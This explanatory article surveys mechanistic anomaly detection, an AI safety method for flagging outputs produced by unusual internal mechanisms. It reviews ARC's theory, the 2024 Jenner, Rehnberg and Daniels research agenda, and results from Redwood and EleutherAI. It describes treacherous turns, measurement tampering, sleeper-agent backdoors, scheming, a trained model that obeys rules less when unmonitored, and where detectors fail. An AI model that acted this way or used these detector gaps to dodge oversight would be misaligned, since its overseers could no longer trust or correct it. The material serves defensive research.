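# The 2024 agenda for empirical mechanistic anomaly detection by Erik Jenner, Viktor Rehnberg and Oliver Daniels

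## What is mechanistic anomaly detection, and what had been tried by early 2024?

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) is a proposed safety method for AI systems. It tries to flag an output when a model produces it by a different internal process from the one it uses on inputs that people already trust, without requiring anyone to understand either process. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, proposed it in November 2022 in Paul Christiano's post *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ARC pursued mostly theory, but by April 2024 a few other groups had run experiments on fairly small models and artificial tasks. That month, Erik Jenner, Viktor Rehnberg and Oliver Daniels listed twelve experimental projects to complement ARC's theoretical work in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*.

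Christiano's example is a diamond in a vault. Several cameras watch the diamond, and a model predicts what they will show over the next hour. Suppose it predicts pictures of a diamond. The reason may be that the diamond will stay where it is. Or it may be that a robber will take the diamond and feed the cameras false pictures, and the model has correctly predicted the false pictures. The output is the same either way. Christiano's suggestion was to take cases where the diamond certainly stayed put, find out what normally leads the model to predict a diamond in those cases, and then check whether each new prediction came about in the same way. (The ELK in his title stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", ARC's name for the broader problem of getting at what a model has worked out about the world when its output doesn't show it.)

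The vault is an example of measurement tampering, in which an AI makes measurements look good when the thing they measure is not. A more ordinary example would be a coding model that forces its unit tests to pass without solving the task. Christiano also hoped to catch a treacherous turn, in which a model behaves well until it can succeed at a takeover. Such a model might answer honestly throughout training because honesty keeps it in use, then give false answers once they would help it. Tests before release would not reveal the problem, because the model's behavior really would be good at that point. Christiano hoped that the false answers would still have different internal causes from the honest ones, and that an alarm would let people shut the system down and retrain it on the input that triggered it. He conceded that even a temporary shutdown could do great harm in some high-stakes situations.

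### The formal problem and the missing definition

ARC starts from a function f that takes an input, runs the model on it, and returns a number measuring some property of the output, such as how strongly the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe. On a trusted set of inputs, D, f varies around its average, E[f]. Given a new input x*, the task is to say how much of the deviation f(x*) − E[f] comes from the causes that make f vary on D, and how much comes from something new. This differs from ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for unusual inputs, because an unusual input may pass through the model in the usual way, while an ordinary-looking one may trigger something in the model that the trusted data never did.

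Experiments usually add an untrusted distribution, which is an unlabeled mix of normal and anomalous inputs. The experimenters know which inputs are anomalous and use this information to evaluate the detector, but not to train it. If they did, the task would be ordinary supervised learning, with a classifier trained on labeled examples of both kinds. MAD is meant for situations where nobody can supply the labels, because the anomalies are cases that human overseers fail to recognize or haven't seen yet.

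There is no accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism. A model uses the same weights on every input, and any two inputs produce somewhat different activations, so someone has to decide which differences matter. ARC wanted to settle this with heuristic arguments, which are formal explanations of a model's behavior that remain open to correction. Proving that a large network will respect object permanence is probably infeasible, but a heuristic argument would only need to explain why the pattern holds on the trusted data. An input x* would then be anomalous if the argument that explains f on D fails to explain f(x*). Christiano wrote that ARC did not yet have an adequate notion of explanation.

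In an interview with podcast host Daniel Filan, ARC researcher Mark Xu described how this should work on a treacherous turn. In his example, a model checks every day whether day 50 has come and attacks if it has, but training stops at day 40. Any decent explanation of the model's good behavior in training has to include the fact that the check always found that day 50 had not come. On day 50 that is no longer true, so the explanation fails and the detector raises an alarm, even if no one knows what the model is about to do.

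The same rule would also flag a model that had only seen dates before 2023 and then saw one from 2024. Xu thought this was manageable when new inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted ones. With a million clean examples, a detector can flag everything it hasn't seen before and still give false alarms on only about one in a million inputs. That guarantee no longer holds if the distribution changes. Filan objected that if "the same kind of reasoning" is loose enough to cover an AI handling a military coup it has never encountered, it may also cover an AI that has always been waiting for its chance to betray people. Xu called the objection "extremely valid", and it does seem to be the central difficulty, because a detector that defines mechanisms too narrowly will flag everything new, while one that defines them too broadly will miss betrayal.

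ARC's partial answer assumes that the diamond can appear safe for several separate reasons, and that people have prepared the trusted data carefully enough to believe that bad reasons account for at most a small share ε of the cases. The detector considers every subset of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of the trusted behavior, and flags a new case if any such subset fails to explain it. For example, suppose ε is 1%, and an undisturbed diamond accounts for 99.9% of the trusted cases and tampering for 0.1%. The undisturbed diamond alone explains enough of the trusted data, so the detector flags a new input that only tampering explains. Unfortunately, it also flags a clever new defense against a robber if there were no robberies in the trusted data. To distinguish such a defense from tampering, Christiano proposed using two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. A successful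 defense keeps the diamond safe, which explains both readings, whereas a tamperer has to fake each reading separately.

### Scoring an input

Without heuristic arguments to work with, researchers in all the early experiments looked for inputs whose activations seemed out of place. Activations are the numbers a neural network computes at its internal layers while processing an input.

The most common tool is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the trusted average, relative to how much the trusted data vary in each direction. For a vector of activations x, with trusted average μ and covariance matrix Σ, it is √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)). Suppose there are two uncorrelated activations with trusted average (0, 0) and variances of 1 and 100. The point (5, 0) then has a distance of √(25/1 + 0/100) = 5, and the point (0, 10) has a distance of √(0/1 + 100/100) = 1. The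 point (5, 0) is more suspicious, even though it is half as far from the average in ordinary distance, because the trusted data often vary by ten units along the second axis but rarely by five along the first. The Mahalanobis distance is a substitute for the definition that ARC lacked, but it measures how unusual activations are, and harmless but unfamiliar inputs can also produce unusual activations.

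Researchers mostly evaluate detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random anomalous input a higher score than a random normal one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.0. Researchers can calculate AUROC without picking a threshold, but anyone who deployed a detector would have to pick one.

The data available to the detector also matters. In online detection, the detector judges each input as it arrives and can learn only from trusted data. In offline detection, it judges a batch of unlabeled, untrusted inputs and can use the statistics of the whole batch. The AI research group EleutherAI expects offline detection to be easier when a system has only a few ways of going wrong, because the batch will contain many examples of each. The batch helps much less if every anomaly is of a new kind.

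### The experiments of 2023

An early online test tried to detect prompt injections, attacks in which text slipped into a prompt makes a language model misbehave. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) turned the activations at each layer into a guess at the model's next word, giving a trajectory of guesses for each prompt. They fitted anomaly detectors on trajectories from normal prompts only. With their "tuned lens", which uses a small trained translator at each layer, AUROC was perfect or nearly so on five tasks. The older "logit lens", which has no trained translator, did worse on most tasks. A simple baseline called SRM, a variant of the Mahalanobis distance, did just as well as the tuned lens overall, scoring worse on one task and better on two.

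The large advantage over the logit lens appears specific to Pythia, one family of models. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) reports a re-run on other model families, in which the logit lens also averaged above 0.99 on those five tasks. Detection was weak with every lens on tasks that test knowledge. An injected prompt also contains different text from a normal one, so a high score here is only modest evidence that a detector has found a change of mechanism.

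Redwood Research, an AI safety group, studied a problem closer to the vault example. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built four tasks, each with several measurements of one underlying fact. In the trusted set, the measurements always match the fact. In the untrusted set, they are sometimes all positive when the fact is false, and the detector has to separate these fake positives from real ones.

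| Task | The underlying fact | The measurements | AUROC for predicting the measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A diamond object is still in a Python list after a "protector" and a "robber" have run their code | The vault's shine, hardness and printed contents | 0.93 to 0.97 |
| Generated stories | The AI in a GPT-4 story will meet its profit target | An auditor's look at the bank's website, a call to the bank, a review of transactions | 0.91 to 0.92 |
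| Text properties | A text meets the last condition on a list | Whether a rewritten text shows positive emotion, predictions and a film reference | 0.75 to 0.84 |
| Function correctness | A Python function does what its description asks | Whether each test case passes | 0.77 to 0.80 |

The main methods start with a language model that has learned to predict the measurements. If predicting a camera image requires working out whether the diamond is there, the activations should contain that information, and a probe (a small classifier that reads activations) might find it. But the activations certainly also encode whether the measurements will look good, and on trusted data the measurements look good exactly when the diamond is there.

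Roger and colleagues tried several solutions to this problem. "Probing for evidence of tampering" uses examples where one measurement shows a diamond and another doesn't, which probably means that an attempt to tamper with the measurements failed. They trained a probe to separate such examples from trusted ones, then applied it to examples where every measurement was positive. It reached an AUROC of 0.93 on the diamonds. "Dirtiness probing" trains a probe to separate trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that fake positives will look stranger than real ones, and reached 0.91. Another method erases from the activations the direction that encodes whether all the measurements are positive, then trains a probe on the trusted data.

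"Exclusion fine-tuning" retrains the model itself. It leaves out the untrusted positives when training the model on the combined verdict but keeps them when training it on the individual measurements, so that the verdict might come to depend only on the diamond. It scored 0.89, but half of the procedure alone scored 0.90, so the theory behind it probably doesn't explain why it worked.

In each task, a probe trained on the true labels serves as the ceiling on performance. On the diamonds, Roger and colleagues write in their results that no method came close to this ceiling, but in their summary and discussion that some nearly matched it, so the size of the gap is unclear. On the stories, the ceiling was almost perfect and they judged the best method "far from perfect", though they again describe the results more favorably in their discussion. On text properties, probing for evidence of tampering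 beat the simple baselines but fell well short of the ceiling.

On the function correctness task, no method beat the simplest baselines, and all fell well short of the ceiling. Roger and colleagues thought the main cause was that even a fairly large code model predicted both the test results and the functions' correctness poorly, so a probe had little knowledge to extract. The best method also relies on disagreement between measurements as a sign of tampering, but in this task, code that is wrong without any tampering often passes some tests and fails others. And a model could predict each test result by checking only the lines of code that the test runs, without working out whether the whole function is right.

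There are also some reasons for caution about the better scores. When Roger and colleagues added a passage to the stories stating whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering, their best method failed. The probe had apparently learned to recognize that an overseer would notice something, which doesn't help against tampering that nobody notices. Their datasets were also fixed, so no AI was under training pressure to evade the detector. However, they showed that a usable threshold can be found without labels. They fitted two bell curves to the unlabeled diamond scores and aimed to let 5% of the fake positives through, and the two best probes let through 3.8% and 3.5%.

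At the end of 2023, EleutherAI experimented with models that had two ways of answering the same question. For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models on each of twelve datasets. The models learned to answer correctly when "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule when "Bob" appeared. In the addition dataset, for example, Bob accepts a sum if it equals the true sum with the first digit increased by one.

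Mallen and colleagues trained the detector using only Alice's easy questions, the easiest quarter of each dataset. At every layer, they trained a probe to predict Alice's answer from the activations. They combined the probes' outputs into one list of features per question, fitted a multivariate Gaussian to those lists, and used the Mahalanobis distance as the anomaly score. Then they tested the detector on the hardest quarter, where it had to score Bob's questions above Alice's. This design is sensible because people can usually vouch for a model's behavior only on questions they can check, and a detector that flags every hard question would be useless.

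A later post by EleutherAI reports the result as an average AUROC of 0.95 across all the quirky datasets, which is a little generous. Mallen and colleagues tried seven kinds of probe, whose averages ran from 0.90 to 0.95, and only the best two reached 0.95. For the five kinds trained on labeled answers, they give an overall figure of 0.94, which is also the figure in the conference version, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. The averages cover eleven datasets and leave out a twelfth, where the easy questions all had the same answer. The post also says that scores came close to 0.99 wherever the models had become strongly quirky, which is true for the best two probes. The low scores came from three datasets, on capital cities, book authors and science questions, where the model behaved much the same under either name and there was less of an anomaly to find.

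A more serious weakness of the test was that every anomalous prompt contained the word "Bob", so a detector could get a perfect score just by detecting that name. EleutherAI acknowledged this in the same post and made the task harder by giving both characters many names.

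## What did Jenner and his coauthors propose, and why?

*Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* is a list of experiments that its authors hoped to run or see others run. It reports no experimental results of its own. Jenner wrote most of the text and published it on April 3, 2024, one minute after a longer introduction to MAD that he had written alone. The three authors had been working on MAD for some months, often part-time. They said they were getting through only a fraction of the obvious experiments, so their claims about what would be easy or useful are informed guesses.

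Jenner and his coauthors were happy for ARC to keep looking for a definition, but thought other people could meanwhile make progress without one by building harder and harder benchmarks, and then better detectors to solve them.

### The case for experiments

Their main argument is that progress in MAD is fairly easy to measure. In a MAD benchmark, the experimenters can score any detector against the known anomalies. Interpretability tools have no such simple score, because someone has to decide whether a tool's output amounts to real understanding. Several kinds of MAD benchmark already existed, including Redwood's tampering tasks, the quirky models and adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail. Jenner and his coauthors thought many easy improvements remained and expected standard machine learning methods to bring steady progress.

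They also expected simple baselines to do well, probably much better than current interpretability techniques. But they thought that any useful interpretability should solve these tasks quite easily. If both claims are right, MAD benchmarks are a demanding test for interpretability, because a tool has to beat a baseline as crude as the Mahalanobis distance before anyone can claim it has found the mechanism. Christiano, writing for ARC in 2022, had similarly argued that interpretability researchers need practical tasks to tell whether they are making progress. The test is only partial, since a detector can score well without helping anyone understand the model.

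Researchers who work on backdoors, adversarial examples or out-of-distribution inputs already have methods to contribute, and some might take up MAD for reasons unrelated to existential risk. Jenner and his coauthors acknowledged two problems with this hope. First, MAD has no well-defined problem statement, so newcomers would have to rely on a collection of examples and their own intuition. Second, the neighboring fields have their own threat models and standards of success, which may not suit someone worried about an AI takeover. The authors were unsure how much this second problem matters in practice.

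Finally, very few people were working on MAD. ARC was mostly doing theory, Redwood had no concrete plans to follow up on its benchmark, and EleutherAI's experiment was a small part of a paper about truthfulness. This makes it more likely that easy results remained, but it isn't evidence that detectors would work in the hard cases.

### New benchmarks

For measurement tampering, Jenner and his coauthors wanted more tasks, and better detection methods than Redwood's mostly simple ones. The new tasks should be about as hard as judging whether a Python function is correct, but with strong reasons to think they can be solved. Redwood's function task lacked such reasons, so the detectors' failure on it is little evidence about MAD. If detectors also failed on a task where the model clearly contained the relevant knowledge, that would count against the whole approach.

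ARC had sketched some similar small tasks. One uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules, in which a small pattern called a glider travels diagonally. Two sensors sit 50 cells apart along the diagonal, and a model predicts their readings. A glider moves one cell every four steps, so it takes 200 steps to get from the first sensor to the second. In training, whenever the second sensor fires exactly 200 steps after the first, the same glider has set off both. The detector then has to recognize cases where two separate gliders produce the same readings.

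Another project is to detect backdoors at run time. A backdoor is a behavior trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a trigger. For example, the AI company Anthropic trained "sleeper agents" that write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert security flaws when it gives 2024. Adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that provoke bad behavior and train the model to behave well on them, can fail to remove such a backdoor. Working out the trigger from the model alone is also very hard. Detection at run time is easier because the detector only has to decide whether the current input sets off a backdoor. It would have to decide as each input arrives, because the backdoors stand in for failures so serious that even one is too many.

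Christiano had suggested a hard version of this test, in which the defender commits to a detection method before the attacker chooses how to plant the backdoor. He thought that if defenders reliably won, it would be meaningful evidence that people can distinguish between mechanisms in a model.

Jenner and his coauthors also wanted to know what makes a MAD task easy or hard. Some tasks give the detector untrusted data to learn from, and others don't. The normal untrusted inputs may closely resemble the trusted ones or differ from them, for example if one set contains easy questions and the other hard ones. Researchers could vary these conditions to see which matter most and which detectors work well under each. Without this knowledge, it is hard to tell whether a detector that scores well on one benchmark is likely to score well on another.

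"Natural mechanism distinction" means telling apart mechanisms that a pretrained model already has. Researchers pick a behavior that the model can produce in more than one way. In one of ARC's examples, a character in a story screams because the model represents the character as either scared or excited. In another, a character answers a factual question wrongly, either because the model lacks the right answer or because it predicts that the character wouldn't know it. Researchers train the detector on cases of one kind and test whether it flags the other. Success would show that detectors can pick up differences that arise in ordinary training, which may be closer to the realistic problem than a planted backdoor is. The experiments are hard to set up because researchers need to know which mechanism the model used in each case, and they can't tell from the story's text alone.

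### Why backdoors are an imperfect stand-in for scheming

The remaining benchmark project is to find better stand-ins for scheming, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue its own aims later. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from September 2024, compares scheming models to backdoored ones. A scheming model behaves like a well-aligned one until it sees signs that it has left training and can defect, much as a backdoored model behaves normally until it encounters its trigger.

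Backdoors differ from treacherous turns in how the bad behavior arises. To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds training examples that pair the trigger with the bad behavior, and training builds a connection between them. A scheming model would carry out a treacherous turn "zero-shot", meaning without any training on that behavior, because it had inferred that it now had an opportunity. Natural mechanism distinction has the same weakness as backdoors, since a pretrained model has learned both of its mechanisms from training examples.

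This matters because some methods work only on behavior that someone has trained in. Jenner and his coauthors give the example of fine-tuning on trusted data, which is a decent defense against backdoors. The defender trains the suspect model a little more on clean inputs to try to remove its response to the trigger. But in the case of a treacherous turn, the trusted data are just normal training data. The model already behaves well on them as part of its strategy, so more of the same training creates no pressure to change its behavior. A method could therefore do very well on a backdoor benchmark and be useless against a scheming model.

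ARC found the same problem with a different defense, in which the defender trains several new models to imitate the suspect model on a sample of inputs and raises an alarm when the suspect disagrees with most of them. If the trigger is a random input, the new models will probably never have seen it, so they show what the suspect would have done without the backdoor. But a scheming model acts on its own careful reasoning about its situation rather than on a random trigger, and training new models from scratch could produce schemers again, for whatever reason it produced the first one.

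Planted backdoors may also be unrealistically easy to detect. Anthropic was surprised at how well simple probes predicted when its sleeper agents were about to misbehave, and warned that the signal might be an artifact of how it had inserted the backdoors.

Jenner and his coauthors suggested adversarial examples and broken spurious correlations as better stand-ins. A spurious correlation is a cue that happened to go along with the right answer in training. For instance, if every cow in the training photos stands on grass, a model may learn to rely on the grass and then fail to recognize a cow on a beach, a mistake nobody trained it to make. They hoped someone would find a still better option.

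A reader proposed an example in a comment on the post. The normal input would be a sum, such as 78 + 92, and the anomalous input would be the same sum followed by text that an algorithm has optimized to make the model answer 170 whatever the sum is. The model gives the right answer both times, but presumably for different reasons. The reply was that this should count as an anomaly, but that when the answer is correct, it is hard to know how much the odd mechanism contributed to it. When the answer is wrong, the anomaly is clearer but may also be much easier to detect.

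Backdoors were still a common choice in 2026. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use them, arguing that researchers cannot reliably obtain models that reason deceptively in natural settings. Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026), in *Training Natural Schemers*, came closer to what the 2024 post asked for. They gave a model the goal of helping as many people as possible over time and taught it how oversight works, but showed it no examples of behaving differently when nobody is watching. Then they rewarded it for following company rules that made it less helpful, such as a rule to push customers toward a plan they didn't need. All of this training happened in sessions where the model could find evidence of monitoring.

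In three test environments, the gap between the model's compliance with and without monitoring grew from 1–18 percentage points to 43–95. The reward training included no unmonitored sessions, so it gave the model no examples of breaking the rules when unwatched. The case is still artificial, because Mitrani Hadida and colleagues implanted the goal on purpose and worded the tasks partly to bring out this kind of reasoning.

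### New detectors

Several of the projects concern methods, and most of these borrow from interpretability. The most direct is to try interpretability tools on MAD benchmarks and to design benchmarks for them. For example, researchers could find a set of components that explains a model's outputs on trusted data, and flag any input whose output those components don't explain. The detector's benchmark score would then indicate how good the explanation was.

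Jordan Taylor, who commented on a draft of the post, suggested interpreting the anomalies that detectors find. Many detectors can show what was unusual about an input, such as exceptionally large activations in one direction. A researcher could investigate that direction to find out whether the anomaly is dangerous, harmless, or the result of a bug in the detector. This could help with the false alarms on unfamiliar but harmless inputs that worried Filan and Xu, though it requires some of the human understanding that MAD was supposed to do without.

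Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are networks that represent a model's activations using a few active features from a very large set, in the hope that a person can interpret each feature. SAEs are hard to evaluate. Jenner and his coauthors proposed running a simple anomaly detector on an SAE's features and checking how much better it performs than the same detector without them. This would measure only one kind of usefulness, because having few active features matters to people who want to understand a model but may not matter for anomaly detection.

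Another project starts from ARC's idea of searching for an explanation that fits the trusted data but fails on the new input, and flagging the input if the search finds one. Jenner and his coauthors thought that less sophisticated detectors could use something similar, and saw an existing backdoor defense called ASSET as an example. The results depend on which explanations the search may consider. If it can leave out any single case, it can find a failing explanation for every input, and the detector will flag them all. Even a restricted search can go wrong. Christiano imagined a billion equally important reasons for the diamond to appear safe, and a detector that allows for bad reasons in one case out of a billion. The detector could then discard any one of the good reasons, and would treat an ordinary case as possible tampering.

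Jenner and his coauthors also wanted to try causal abstractions. A causal abstraction is a simpler model of a network's computation. Its parts correspond to parts of the network, and intervening on corresponding parts has matching effects. A detector could fit a causal abstraction to the trusted data and flag inputs on which it no longer matches the network. They thought causal abstractions were less general than heuristic arguments, but researchers could already use them on large models, so experiments could test how well a workable notion of "mechanism" detects anomalies.

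The last two projects, attacking detectors and training models against them, would show whether a detector still works against attempts to evade it.

To make these comparisons easier, Jenner and his coauthors were developing *cupbearer*, a Python library named after the servant who tastes the king's wine for poison. Its common interface lets researchers run a new detector on every existing task, or every existing detector on a new task. It also includes some baselines, though "currently not that many", according to its documentation. NAISS's *Machine Learning Safety* (2023) records that Rehnberg, at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, had computing time for the work from October 2023. The code dates from March 2023, and in August 2025 the software index Ecosyste.ms showed no changes since January 2025.

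### Objections and replies

Jenner and his coauthors raise three objections to their own proposal. One is that researchers can score a detector only where they know the right answers, and such benchmarks may all represent the real problem poorly, which might also be hard to notice. The authors call this a serious concern and hope to reduce it by building many benchmarks that each isolate one expected difficulty, looking for methods that do well on all of them, and making the tests harder than reality, for instance by attacking the detectors. This seems reasonable for difficulties that researchers can foresee. It helps less if all the benchmarks share a flaw, as they would if the experimenters had trained every anomaly into the model.

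Jenner and his coauthors also consider the objection that MAD is unnecessary. In the short term, developers could rely on AI control, which means safeguards designed to work even if a model tries to get around them. In the long term, only something as ambitious as ARC's theory may be good enough. The authors reply that they favor pursuing all of these in parallel, and that so few researchers worked on MAD that a few more would be well worth having. This is a reason for the next researcher to work on MAD, but it doesn't show that MAD would add anything if AI control worked well.

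The best-supported objection is that real cases often have extra structure that a generic detector ignores. Developers may have failed attempts at tampering to learn from, or a handful of known anomalies. They can also make up anomalies, as with coup probes, which are classifiers trained on human-written examples of dangerous behavior such as takeover attempts. Redwood's results support the objection, since the method that did best on most of its datasets learned from failed tampering. Jenner and his coauthors were enthusiastic about specialized methods too, but thought it better to start with generic ones, to learn systematically what works and to provide baselines for the specialized methods. They conceded that focusing on specific applications might be better overall.

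## Did detectors work on the quirky language models?

EleutherAI soon tested generic detectors fairly thoroughly. The detectors were nearly perfect on arithmetic questions but unreliable on everything else, and they did worse on the more capable of the two models tested. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose) reported the full results in April 2025, following two research updates. The first update dates from July 2024 or later, because it uses Llama 3.1, which Meta released that month.

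### A harder version of the task

To stop detectors from succeeding just by recognizing a name, EleutherAI replaced Alice with 16 "Alice-like" names and Bob with 16 "Bob-like" ones. The researchers fine-tuned the models on all 32 names and on questions of every difficulty, so the models could learn which names went with the faulty rule. The detectors' trusted data came from the easiest quarter of the questions and used only four of the Alice-like names. The test questions came from the hardest quarter and used the other twelve Alice-like names and twelve of the Bob-like names.

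As a result, every test question, anomalous or not, was harder than the trusted ones and contained a name the detector had never seen. A detector that reacted only to unfamiliar names or hard questions would score about 0.5.

When EleutherAI re-ran its 2023 method with the extra names, the scores fell significantly. This was surprising because the method used probes trained to predict the model's answer, and a good probe should have ignored the name. Johnston and colleagues found much the same with the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral 7B. The extra names made detection harder, or at least no easier, on every task except modular addition. The 2023 detectors had probably succeeded partly by picking up on the name "Alice".

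The researchers developed their methods on Mistral and held back Llama 3.1 8B until they had finished comparing the methods. That was sensible, since the best of several dozen detectors on one model may lead partly by luck. They dropped two of the twelve original tasks, on book authors and capital cities, because the models hadn't learned the quirk well enough. Five of the remaining ten tasks were arithmetic. The other five were about which hemisphere a city is in, whether its population exceeds some number, whether a text is positive (Sentiment), whether one statement follows from another (NLI, for "natural language inference"), and whether an answer to a science question is right (SciQ).

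### How the detectors worked

The baseline was again the Mahalanobis distance on activations. The detector calculates it at each layer and can use one layer's score or combine the scores from all layers. The researchers also tried the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its nearest neighbors are.

Attribution patching comes closer to the idea of a mechanism, because it estimates how much each part of the network affected the answer. All the questions have yes-or-no answers, so the researchers looked at S, the difference between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No". They wanted to know how much S would change if they replaced the output of one attention head (a component that carries information between words) with that head's average output. Re-running the model for every head would be slow, so attribution patching uses an approximation:

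ΔS ≈ (o′ − o)ᵀ ∂S/∂o

Here o is the head's actual output, o′ is the replacement, and ∂S/∂o is how fast S changes with small changes in o. If the replacement changes the output by 2 units in some direction, and S rises by 0.5 for each unit, the estimated effect is 1. For each question, the effects of all the heads in a layer form a list, and the detector looks for unusual lists. Johnston and colleagues reasoned that where Alice and Bob would disagree, some change inside the network might switch the answer from one's to the other's, and that switch might show up in the list.

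For the SAE detectors, the researchers extracted features by running activations from two of Llama's layers through a sparse autoencoder. One detector used a simplified Mahalanobis distance that treats the features as independent. The other measured novelty directly by counting the features that were active on a test question but never on the trusted data.

The best detector used "quantum entropy", a score adapted from a backdoor defense called SPECTRE. EleutherAI credits Jenner with suggesting it. This offline method rescales the activations so that the trusted data vary equally in every direction, then finds the direction in which the rescaled test data vary most. If the test data contain many anomalies of one kind, those anomalies may well cause this variation. The final score is a compromise between the ordinary Mahalanobis distance and the distance along that direction.

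For example, suppose the trusted data have a variance of 1 in each of two directions after rescaling, while the test data have a variance of 1 in the first and 25 in the second. If the trusted average is (0, 0), the points (4, 0) and (0, 4) are equally far from it, so they have the same Mahalanobis distance. Quantum entropy gives (0, 4) the higher score because the test data are unusually spread out in that direction.

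The quirky task suits this method because Bob-like questions are common in the test data and all follow one faulty rule. A rare anomaly would have much less effect on the variance. The extra variance may also come from something harmless, such as the difference between easy and hard questions.

### The scores

The table gives the average AUROC for the main detectors. The averages for activations cover ten tasks on Llama and nine on Mistral, where the squaring task is missing.

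| Detector | Setting | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum entropy on activations | Offline | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Mahalanobis distance on activations | Online | 0.816 or 0.871 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor on activations | Online | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Mahalanobis distance on attribution effects | Online | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Local outlier factor on attribution effects | Online | 0.850 | 0.730 |
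| Simplified Mahalanobis distance on SAE features | Online | Not reported | 0.729 |
| Count of new SAE features | Online | Not reported | 0.737 |

EleutherAI gave 0.871 for the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral in its first update, but Johnston and colleagues gave 0.816 in the paper, without explaining the difference. The Mahalanobis distance on activations is the best online detector on Mistral if the figure is 0.871, but it is behind both of the attribution detectors in the table if the figure is 0.816. It beats both of them on Llama.

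SAE features made almost no difference, and the detectors that used them scored slightly below the plain Mahalanobis distance. Jenner and his coauthors had proposed this comparison as a test of whether SAEs are useful, and EleutherAI had hoped that anomalies would be easier to see once an SAE had separated the activations into distinct features. Across tasks and layers, the count of new features had a correlation of 0.99 with the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. The researchers also tried a normalizing flow, a network that reshapes activations into a simpler distribution, and it scored 0.737. Johnston and colleagues concluded that most detectors based on activations "end up drawing the same distinctions".

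This test is somewhat unfair to SAEs. The researchers trained theirs on the original Llama, before the fine-tuning that introduced the quirks, so it may have had no feature for the new behavior.

Attribution patching had a correlation of only 0.60 with the activation baseline, so it did pick up different information. In the first update, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.57 on activations and 0.91 on attribution effects for Mistral's NLI task. In several cases, activation detectors did no better than chance and attribution detectors did modestly better, while the reverse was much less common. EleutherAI couldn't combine the two into a better detector. On Mistral, averaging the two kinds of score gave 0.843 and joining the two sets of features gave 0.850, both below the 0.871 for activations alone.

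Choosing a layer was also difficult. On Llama's Sentiment task, the Mahalanobis distance on attribution effects scored 0.809 at layer 31, but 0.322 when the detector combined all the layers. A score that low means the detector ranked most pairs of questions in the wrong order. Someone using the detector in practice would have no labeled anomalies, so they couldn't tell that layer 31 was the one to use.

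The attribution detectors may also have used the wrong components. In a separate experiment, EleutherAI took prompts identical except for the character's name and swapped activations between them. On several tasks, a connection between two of Mistral's last MLP layers (the parts of the network that process each word position separately) seemed to play a large role in switching between Alice's behavior and Bob's. Patching attention heads could not have revealed this connection. The experiment needs known examples of Bob's behavior, so it can't serve as a detector, but it suggests that some of the difference between the characters is located in a fairly specific part of the network.

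Two other methods did poorly. The first, inspired by Anthropic's success at catching sleeper agents with simple probes, used a probe trained to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements. It averaged only 0.642 on Mistral. The second rephrased each question and measured how much the answer changed. It scored 0.506, about the same as guessing.

EleutherAI also briefly tried its detectors on adversarial images. The Mahalanobis distance scored about 0.8 on a standard image classifier, depending on the layer, but did no better than chance on one hardened against such images. Attribution patching did slightly better than chance on the hardened classifier. The researchers didn't test whether an attacker could fool the detectors themselves.

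### How much do the failures count against MAD?

On Llama, the online detectors averaged between 0.890 and 0.971 on each of the five arithmetic tasks, but between 0.415 and 0.529 on each of the other five. Quantum entropy did somewhat better but showed the same divide, scoring 1.000 on every arithmetic task and averaging about 0.58 on the rest.

| Task | Quantum entropy, Mistral | Quantum entropy, Llama | Average of online detectors, Llama | Complication |
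|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hemisphere | 1.000 | 0.622 | 0.524 | Llama had not learned the quirk |
| NLI | 0.814 | 0.571 | 0.529 | Llama had not learned the quirk |
| SciQ | 0.637 | 0.386 | 0.415 | Llama had not learned the quirk; extreme label shift |
| Population | 1.000 | 0.538 | 0.494 | Extreme label shift |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.789 | 0.528 | None reported |

Three of these five failures provide very little evidence about MAD, because the change in behavior that the detectors were meant to find wasn't there. EleutherAI measured how "quirky" each model was by checking whether each character's prompts made the model favor that character's answers over the other's. On the hard questions in Hemisphere, NLI and SciQ, Llama's score was below zero, so at least one character didn't behave as intended.

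Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded such cases, but their averages include them. Without those three tasks, the average on Llama rises from 0.791 to 0.904 for quantum entropy and from 0.741 to 0.857 for the Mahalanobis distance. These higher averages make the detectors look better than they are, since five of the seven remaining tasks are arithmetic.

The SciQ and Population data were also flawed because a question's difficulty nearly determined its answer. In SciQ, over 99% of the easy questions had the answer "true" and over 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false". A detector trained almost entirely on "true" answers may flag "false" as anomalous even when Alice gives it correctly. In Population, the answer was "true" for all of Alice's easy questions and none of her hard ones. The difficulty measure treated large cities as easy, and their populations are more likely to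 exceed the number in the question.

That can't be the whole explanation for Population, because the detectors worked on Mistral, which had the same data. Quantum entropy scored 1.000 and the local outlier factor 0.987. When EleutherAI plotted Mistral's activations at layer 16, normal and anomalous questions were clearly separated along the direction of greatest variation, while easy and hard questions differed along the next one. The label shift was therefore visible in the activations but didn't obscure the anomalies. Llama had also learned the quirk on this task, but nearly every detector performed close to chance on it.

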